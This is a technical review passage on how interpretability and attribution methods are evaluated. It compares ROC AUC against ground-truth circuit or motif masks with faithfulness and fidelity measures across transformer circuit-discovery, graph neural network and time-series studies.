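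Hanna and colleagues solve this problem with integrated gradients. In step 4, their variant, EAP-IG, uses the average gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, most of which give a nonzero gradient. Five blends were enough in their tests, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

### An ROC curve for a method without a ranking

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) method tests edges one at a time rather than scoring them all at once. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it patches each incoming edge and measures how much the KL divergence from the original model rises. If the rise is below a threshold τ, it removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

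Each threshold therefore gives one subgraph, with one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate. To get a curve, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted a point for each. They kept only the points that no other point beat and joined them with "pessimistic" steps, assuming no gain between one point and the next.

The area under this curve differs from the usual AUC. An edge can be in the subgraph for a high threshold but missing from the one for a lower threshold, so the curve may not correspond to a single ranking of the edges. The area also depends on how many thresholds the researcher tries. If there is only one subgraph, and it contains 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, the steps give an area of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while straight lines would give 0.85. Adding thresholds can raise the area but never lower it, because points that don't improve the curve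 drop out. Researchers need the mask to decide which points drop out, and they don't have one when studying a new task.

### AUCs on three hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the components by gradient descent, and head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient estimate much like EAP's. With KL divergence as the measure, the AUCs over edges were:

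| Task | Edges in model | Edges in circuit | Prevalence | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 32,923 | 1,041 | 3.2% | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-than | 32,923 | 262 | 0.8% | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 | 2.7% | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the same three tasks. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks and ACDC on the third. On docstring, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone. Researchers kept using these circuits as a reference. For example, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports ROC AUCs against them, but for components instead of edges.

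With so many negatives, a ranking can have a high AUC and still contain many errors. If ACDC's AUC on greater-than came from a single ranking, an average of about 4,800 edges outside the circuit would rank above each edge inside it. The average would be about 4,200 on IOI and only 24 on docstring, where the model is much smaller. Even with an AUC of 0.99 on greater-than, an average of about 327 outside edges would rank above each circuit edge, more than the whole circuit contains. A subgraph with half of the greater-than circuit and 1% of the other edges would have 131 circuit edges and 327 others, a precision of 29%.

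Each task has one mask, and the scores are averaged over prompts, so there is no choice to make between per-instance and pooled AUC. But this also means that each AUC is based on a single circuit. The 1,041 edges in the IOI mask aren't independent tests, because they come from 26 heads and the MLPs connected to them, and a method that misses a head misses all of its edges. ACDC's lead of 0.046 over subnetwork probing on IOI therefore comes from one circuit, measured on 50 prompts from one sentence template.

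The results also depend heavily on settings. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own measure, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.461 on greater-than. Head importance scoring, the weakest method in the table, then had the highest AUC on IOI, at 0.836. The masks were the same in both comparisons.

### Circuits that match the mask but do not work

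Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Their own measurements on docstring show how serious this can be. They kept only the edges of a circuit, patched all the others, and compared the result with the full model:

| Subgraph of the docstring model | Edges | KL divergence from full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
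| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found circuit (the mask) | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, run on logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The hand-found circuit has a negative mean logit difference, so on average it favours a wrong variable name. The 34-edge ACDC circuit closely resembles it and fails in the same way. The 98-edge circuit favours the correct name on average, although at least 61 of its edges count as false positives. An explainer that reproduced the hand-found circuit perfectly would get an AUC of 1, even though that circuit favours a wrong name on average.

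The other two masks are better. The IOI circuit on its own has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The greater-than circuit puts 72 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 84 for the full model. Even so, in *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found components outside the manually identified IOI circuit that affect GPT-2's answers more than some of those inside it. Patching the first-layer MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the original study had not examined the MLPs.

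Hanna and colleagues tested directly whether matching a hand-found circuit makes a circuit faithful. They patch every edge outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance survives. With b for the model's score on clean prompts, b′ for its score on corrupted prompts and m for the circuit's score,

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0. For greater-than, the faithfulness of the equivalent circuit was 0.51. The 90% refers to component overlap, and two circuits can share most of their components while connecting them differently. But component overlap was also the evidence that had made EAP look reliable.

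A single missing edge can make a circuit fail. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 must choose between "is" and "are", EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP ranked the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. An error like this barely lowers AUC. If a task in GPT-2 small needs only a chain of three edges, and an explainer ranks them 1st, 2nd and 500th out of 32,491, the AUC is 0.995, but a circuit made of the top 400 edges passes nothing from input to output.

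Hanna and colleagues also compared both estimates with exact patching. Over the full ranking, EAP agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG did. Among roughly the top 50 edges, EAP-IG agreed better, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on the tasks tested, often much more so. Choosing between them with a measure that weights the whole ranking equally would therefore have favored EAP, the worse method.

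Overlap is still somewhat informative about faithfulness. When Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on another task, faithfulness correlated strongly with the overlap of the two circuits (0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges). Much of this correlation comes from pairs with almost no overlap or almost complete overlap, and overlap predicted little for the pairs in between. For example, the circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.20 on the category task.

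Faithfulness can also mislead, because a circuit may perform well precisely because it omits components that lower the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suspect this of one EAP-IG circuit that recovered the model's full performance when circuits from exact patching did not. Omitting those components would lower the AUC, provided that the ground-truth mask included them.

### Models with a known circuit

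One way to get a reliable mask is to build the circuit into the model. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, much as researchers set the weights of graph networks by hand. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models. One reverses a list and has a circuit of 15 edges, and the other computes the proportion of "x" in the input so far and has a circuit of 10 edges.

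ACDC found both circuits in the compiled models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, when it replaced activations with zeros, but its AUCs were only 0.200 and 0.679 when it used activations from corrupted inputs. With KL divergence as the measure, zeros did worse than corrupted activations on all three trained models, so tuning ACDC on the compiled models would have led to the wrong setting. Zeros lowered its AUC from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI, from 0.853 to 0.701 on greater-than and from 0.982 to 0.906 on docstring.

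Gupta and colleagues point out that Tracr models differ greatly from trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. For InterpBench, they instead trained 86 small transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. The training assigns each step of the program to a component and then enforces two conditions:

- If the component's activation comes from a different input, the output must change exactly as it would if the same step of the program received that input.
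- If a component outside the circuit gets an activation from a different input, the output must not change.

The weights of the finished models look much more like those of ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues computed edge AUCs for five methods on 16 of the models, a much broader basis than three hand-found circuits. ACDC did significantly better than both versions of subnetwork probing and than EAP, which did poorly. They found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, though a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

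EAP did poorly on InterpBench even though it did well on the hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues suspect the cause is the training, which continued until the models met both conditions on every validation example and left very small gradients. If they are right, EAP's AUC on InterpBench partly reflects how long the models trained.

The circuits are also less certain than those of a compiled program. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the circuits affected the output. In one model, zeroing the median outside component changed the output 75% of the time. They regard patching with zeros as unreliable because it puts the network in states that never occur in normal use. With the other kinds of patching, the outside components had almost no effect, so the mask is correct for the kind of patching used in training. The conditions also apply to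 whole components, so the labels of individual edges are based on the program's structure rather than a direct test of each edge.

### AUC and faithfulness side by side

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses both approaches. It reports an edge AUC for one model with a known circuit, a transformer trained to do IOI with the InterpBench method. For four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and plots it against size. The area under this curve, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. The area between the curve and the line at faithfulness 1, the circuit-model distance (CMD), measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so a CMD of 0 is best.

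The benchmark includes information flow routes, which scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, without patching anything. The results for IOI were:

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, patching with learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
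| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of components, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

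Gupta and colleagues describe their models as a worst case, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a small model won't give faithful results in a large one. Exact patching is a counterexample. Its AUC on the known circuit is worse than random scores would get, but it has the best CMD on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is slow, so it was run on fewer prompts, and because it tests each edge separately when edges can matter in combination. Information flow routes, by contrast, matches EAP-IG with blended inputs on the known circuit, but its circuits are hardly better than random ones on Qwen and worse than random on the larger Gemma and Llama models.

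The ten methods other than random scoring form 45 pairs. On GPT-2 small, the method with the higher AUC has the better CMD in 19 pairs and the worse CMD in another 19, with ties in the remaining seven. Nearly half of the disagreements involve exact patching. On Qwen, AUC and CMD agree in 32 pairs and disagree in 12. AUC on the known circuit is therefore some guide to performance on Qwen but not on GPT-2 small. Small differences in AUC probably mean little here, since random scores averaged 0.44 over three tries instead of the expected 0.5.

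CMD has a weakness much like that of AUC with easy negatives. It weights all circuit sizes from 0 to 100% of the edges equally, so circuits with more than half of the edges get half of the weight. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% of the edges and worked perfectly from 2% would have a CMD of about 0.015, which looks excellent in the table. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, more than the greater-than circuit contains.

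This may help explain a June 2026 result that seems to contradict the table. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC at equal circuit sizes. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. On InterpBench, the two methods' edge AUCs had not differed significantly. According to the paper, EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the top k edges can be disconnected pieces that don't form a working circuit.

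How researchers turn the ranking into a circuit therefore matters as much as the ranking. Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output, adding only edges that lead into a component already in it. This gave more faithful circuits than taking the k highest-scoring edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition, based on MIB, that ranked circuit-finding methods by their faithfulness curves. It reports that combining several methods and filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable were both particularly effective.

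## Whether AUC agrees with tests of faithfulness

Fidelity, the most common alternative to AUC, needs no ground-truth mask. In published comparisons, the two measures sometimes rank explainers in the same order but often do not, so researchers cannot assume that one can replace the other. Few of these experiments can show which measure is wrong when the two disagree.

### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

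Fidelity⁺, which should be high, is the drop in the model's probability for its predicted class when an evaluator removes the highlighted part of the input. Fidelity⁻, which should be low, is the drop when the evaluator keeps only that part. Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of being toxic. Without the highlighted atoms, the probability drops to 0.20, so fidelity⁺ is 0.75 and the prediction depends on at least some of those atoms. With only the highlighted atoms, the probability is 0.90, so fidelity⁻ is 0.05 and those atoms are almost enough to reproduce the original probability. Some researchers check only whether the predicted class changes.

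Highlighting the whole graph gives a perfect fidelity⁻, so the measure is comparable only between explanations of similar size. A harder problem is that the altered graph may be unlike anything in the training data. A toxic group cut out of its molecule is only a few atoms, while the network learned from whole molecules. *GInX-Eval* illustrates this with a network trained on MUTAG, whose internal representations of highlighted toxic fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The network classified the fragments as non-toxic. Fidelity⁻ is poor in such a case, and we can't tell from the score whether the explanation missed something or the network failed on an unfamiliar input.

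The method of removal also affects the result. An evaluator can delete edges, which may break the graph into pieces, or keep them with a weight of zero. *GInX-Eval* compared the two methods on six datasets, and the three most faithful explainers differed between them on every dataset except Benzene.

### Training on the altered graphs

One remedy is to train the network on altered graphs before testing it on them. For each explainer, *GInX-Eval* removes the top-ranked 10% of edges from all training and test graphs, then the top 20%, and so on. It fine-tunes the trained network at each level and records the test error. If the error rises, the removed edges carried information that the network could not get from the rest of the graph.

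A check on synthetic graphs that contain either a house or a grid motif shows why fine-tuning helps. When the researchers removed the edges outside the motif first, which should not reduce accuracy, the original network's accuracy fell but the fine-tuned network's did not.

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, train one network from scratch on only the edges that an explainer ranks highest, and another on only those it ranks lowest. If the network trained on the lowest-ranked edges predicts well, the explainer overlooked useful edges. They draw conclusions only when a new network predicts well, because a failure could also come from poor optimisation or from differences between the training and test graphs.

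They test on unaltered graphs because removing edges can create clues. In BA-2motifs, for example, the leftover edges sometimes formed house or ring patterns that could reveal the class. They also point out that a network can still use the elements of atoms left without bonds, which inflated its accuracy on MUTAG when few bonds remained.

Both procedures measure how useful the edges are to a network after further training, not how much the original network used them. Suppose every toxic molecule in a dataset has two chemical groups that each indicate toxicity, and the network uses only the first. An exact explanation highlights that group. When the evaluator removes it and fine-tunes the network, the network can switch to the second group, so the error does not rise and the exact explanation looks uninformative.

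### Agreement in a comparison of four explainers

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found close agreement between tests of faithfulness and scores against ground truth. Their necessity score is the share of instances where removing the explanation changes the predicted class, and their sufficiency score is the share where keeping only the explanation preserves it. They compare the harmonic mean of these two scores with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall against the ground-truth mask. Unlike AUC, F1 scores a chosen set of edges instead of a ranking.

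On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a subset of MUTAG, the combined score ranked four explainers in exactly the same order as F1. When Tan and colleagues replaced F1 with plain accuracy, Kendall's rank correlation was still 1 on Tree-Cycles but 0.66 on the other two datasets. The separate scores show where the agreement comes from:

| Dataset | Explainer | Necessity | Sufficiency | F1 against mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
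| BA-Shapes | CF² | 77% | 68% | 67% |
| BA-Shapes | Gem | 61% | 52% | 64% |
| BA-Shapes | GNNExplainer | 72% | 46% | 60% |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 75% | 41% | 57% |
| MUTAG subset | CF² | 97% | 100% | 73% |
| MUTAG subset | GNNExplainer | 72% | 97% | 69% |
| MUTAG subset | Gem | 83% | 76% | 55% |
| MUTAG subset | CF-GNNExplainer | 96% | 7% | 47% |

Sufficiency alone ranks the explainers in the same order as F1 on both datasets. Necessity has a rank correlation of zero with F1 on both, and on Tree-Cycles it is 100% for every explainer. The agreement with F1 therefore comes entirely from sufficiency, the test that keeps only the explanation.

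Part of the agreement may also come from the number of edges each explainer highlights. On the MUTAG subset, CF-GNNExplainer highlights about eight edges and the others about 15. Highlighting more edges tends to raise both sufficiency and recall, whether or not the explainer has identified what the network relies on. This cannot explain the result on BA-Shapes, where all four explainers highlight about six edges.

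The choice of MUTAG molecules also makes AUC more likely to agree with tests of faithfulness. Tan and colleagues kept 448 mutagenic molecules that contain a carbon ring with an NO₂ group and 1,853 harmless molecules that do not. They left out 1,953 mutagenic molecules without the group and 83 harmless ones with it. In the remaining data the marked group determines the label, and their network was 98% accurate. AUC and the faithfulness tests might not agree on a benchmark where the network can use something outside the mask.

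### The mask as an explanation

*GInX-Eval* evaluates the ground-truth mask as if an explainer had produced it, and compares it with random scores and an inverted mask, in which marked edges score 0 and unmarked edges score 1. By definition, the expected AUCs are 1 for the ground-truth mask, 0.5 for random scores and 0 for the inverted mask.

A faithfulness score based on keeping only the explanation gave a very different ranking. The true mask scored only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 on every dataset with a mask except Benzene. Random attributions ranked first on BA-2motifs, and the inverted mask was by far the best on MNISTbin, a set of graphs made from handwritten digits. *GInX-Eval* attributes these results to unfamiliar inputs and concludes that the score cannot distinguish between a subgraph that misled the network and a mask that differs from what the network uses.

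The size of the explanations is another likely cause. The MNISTbin mask marks 23.5% of the edges, so the inverted mask keeps the other 76.5%. Random scores give nearly every edge some weight. In both cases the network receives much more of the graph than it would with the true mask, which makes the original prediction easier to preserve. The faithfulness score is probably at fault here, because it compares explanations of very different sizes.

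After fine-tuning, the evidence for the ground-truth mask was stronger. The error rose when the evaluators removed the marked edges first, and stayed constant when they removed the unmarked edges first. But on every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges raised the error about as much as removing the marked ones.

On BA-2motifs, this may happen because random removal usually breaks the ring. A graph with a ring has 25 edges, five of them in the ring, so removing seven edges at random has an 84% chance of breaking it. A random ranking can therefore do nearly as much damage as a perfect one, although their AUCs are 0.5 and 1. This doesn't explain the result on MUTAG, where the mask covers 3.9% of the edges, or about one bond in a molecule with 31. Removing three bonds at random would hit that bond only about one time in ten. The damage on MUTAG may come from losing bonds in general,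 which would mean that the network does not depend much on the marked ones.

Groß and colleagues cite *GInX-Eval* for the claim that several popular explainers "perform no better than random edge ranking despite strong AUROC scores". *GInX-Eval* does report that the edges removed using Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer were less informative than randomly chosen ones. But its comparison with AUC gives only the order of the explainers, after cutting each explanation to ten edges, so it does not show how strong the AUCs were.

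The random baseline is a bigger problem for the remark. On most of the datasets, the true mask did no better than random edges either, so an explainer with a perfect AUC would have failed the same test. A tie with random edges is therefore weak evidence against an explainer. A result clearly below random is stronger evidence, but even then the fine-tuned network may have replaced the information that the explainer found.

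How good GNNExplainer looks depends heavily on this baseline. Rezaei and colleagues found that it performed about as well as random edge scores and treated this as a failure. It also performed about as well as random scores in the *GInX-Eval* tests, but there it counted as one of the best explainers because random scores did so well.

Groß and colleagues consider their explanations faithful by construction because the node contributions add up exactly to the prediction. This rules out some errors, but it does not guarantee that the explanations identify the nodes that mattered. Integrated gradients has a similar property, yet on hand-set networks it credited atoms outside the motif.

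### Opposite verdicts on time series

Baer and colleagues compared normalised PR AUC with a degradation score. They replaced the values in a time series one by one, once starting from the highest attribution and once from the lowest. The degradation score is the average gap between the model's probabilities in the two orders. It is positive if the probability falls more when the highest-ranked values are replaced first.

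Each series has 150 time steps of random noise with one added pattern: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. For each pattern, the two classes differ only in its height or only in its length, which gives eight datasets. Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime on each dataset and ran three explainers on 300 test series.

The PR AUC was higher for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was higher for the other class in six of them. Rank correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

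Baer and colleagues conclude that PR AUC measures whether an explainer locates the pattern, while the degradation score measures how sensitive the network is to changes at the highlighted steps. They add that the mask may cover more steps than the network needs, because a network can recognise a level shift from the points where it starts and ends. An explanation that marks only those points misses most of the mask, and replacing a few single steps may not change the prediction much. This fits the low values of both measures on the level-shift datasets.

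The results also depend on the network, which the overall averages don't show. The table gives the results for feature occlusion, an explainer that covers parts of the series and records the change in output. The degradation scores are averages over replacement with zeros and with random noise.

| Pattern | Network | PR AUC, weaker class | PR AUC, stronger class | Degradation, weaker class | Degradation, stronger class |
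|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, different heights | ResNet | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Sine wave, different heights | InceptionTime | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Sine wave, different lengths | ResNet | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Sine wave, different lengths | InceptionTime | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

"Stronger" means the taller or longer pattern. With the same data, masks and explainer, the two measures contradict each other for ResNet but agree for InceptionTime.

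One possible reason is how the network classifies a series whose pattern has been replaced with noise. Every training series contains a pattern from one class or the other, so a series without a pattern belongs to neither, but the network must still assign it to one. If ResNet assigns such series to the stronger class, its probability for that class stays high whichever values the evaluator replaces. The degradation score would then be near zero even for a perfect explanation, which would be a flaw in the score. Plotting the probability separately for each order of replacement would test this, since both curves should stay high for the stronger class.

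### Testing explanations on unfamiliar data

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge an explanation by whether it helps a new network. Their Explanation Generalization Score (EGS) takes five steps:

1. Run an explainer on trained networks and find the connected pattern that it highlights most often.
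2. Mark every occurrence of this pattern as relevant.
3. Train a new network with a penalty that discourages it from using any other nodes.
4. Test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs, for example in molecular weight or in the number of motifs.
5. Report the percentage change in balanced accuracy compared with a network trained without the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. Their main table uses the ground-truth mask as the explanation, and all 32 scores in it are positive, from 0.01% to 10.58%. They take this as evidence that the mask marks what causes the label.

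Each reported score is the highest of three, one for each group of unfamiliar test graphs, which weakens the evidence. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the highest would be positive seven times in eight, so about 28 of the 32 scores would be positive by chance.

Many explainers scored exactly zero on the TRIANGLE dataset because the most common pattern in their explanations was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. All nodes then counted as relevant, so there was nothing to penalize and the new network trained as usual. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about the original explanations.

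EGS also does not test faithfulness to the explained model. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful explanation would steer the new network towards snow, making it less accurate on photographs without snow. Like AUC against a well-made mask, EGS gives higher scores to explanations that identify the cause of the label. It could help to check a mask, but it cannot show whether AUC or fidelity is right when they disagree about what a particular network uses.

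### The case for AUC over fidelity

Tai and colleagues study networks that score their own edges and then predict from the weighted graph. Their method, Self-Denoising, runs such a network a second time on its own explanation and lowers the edge scores that changed between the two runs. With GIN layers, it raised AUC in all 16 combinations of four network designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. Fidelity⁻ improved in some cases and got worse in others.

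They argue that AUC is the better guide here, for two reasons. Both fidelity measures use altered graphs, and fidelity⁺ is especially unreliable because the network never trained on what remains after removing an explanation. Fidelity⁻ also favours explanations that keep too much. The clearest example is GAT, a network that scores edges by attention, on the Mutagenicity dataset:

| Version of GAT | AUC | Predictions that change with only the explanation | Average edge score |
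|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.917 | 0.37% | 0.89 |
| With Self-Denoising | 0.931 | 1.22% | 0.74 |
| Trained to repeat its own explanations | 0.818 | 0.00% | 1.00 |
| The same, with a penalty on explanation size | 0.983 | 0.61% | 0.10 |

The version trained to repeat its explanations scores best on fidelity⁻. It gives almost every edge a score of 1, so its "explanation" is the whole graph and the prediction cannot change. Fidelity⁻ is clearly misleading here, but AUC does not reveal the problem either, because the AUC of 0.818 comes from tiny differences between scores that a reader would see as identical.

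Considering the average edge score removes much of the disagreement. The version with the size penalty reduces the average score to about 0.10 and still preserves more than 99% of its predictions. Judged on fidelity⁻ and size together, it is the most convincing of the four, and it also has the highest AUC. The example is therefore a good reason to report size alongside fidelity⁻, but a weaker reason to replace fidelity⁻ with AUC.

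In another case, we cannot tell from the results which measure is faulty. With GraphSAGE layers instead of GIN, a network called SMGNN had an AUC of 0.997 on BA-2motifs, yet 28% of its predictions changed when it received only its own explanation as input. SMGNN weights the edges before every prediction, so feeding the explanation back applies the weights twice. The predictions could have changed because of this repeated weighting or because the network depends on edges outside the motif.

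Tai and colleagues acknowledge that AUC is valid only if the mask is reliable, and they rely on earlier work that checked the masks against networks of this kind. If a network uses a shortcut that the check missed, a method that moves its scores closer to the mask will raise AUC while making the explanation less faithful.

### Agreement that says little about the model

AUC and fidelity scores can agree without either detecting an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a network recognises houses by their triangle. A program that only searches each graph for houses has an AUC of 1 against the house mask. Removing the house also removes the triangle, which changes the prediction, and keeping only the house preserves the prediction. The program therefore gets excellent fidelity scores too, if the network handles the altered graphs normally.

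A random explainer does worse on average by all three measures. AUC and fidelity would therefore agree perfectly in a comparison of the two explainers, although the better-scoring one uses no information about the network. On the hand-set networks of Matuszek and colleagues, a perfect AUC guarantees perfect fidelity at some threshold.

Training a second network that recognises houses by their square would not expose the program, because the square is also part of the house and all the scores would stay the same. A search for smaller explanations would expose it, because the triangle alone preserves the first network's prediction with three edges instead of six, and the square alone preserves the second network's prediction with four.
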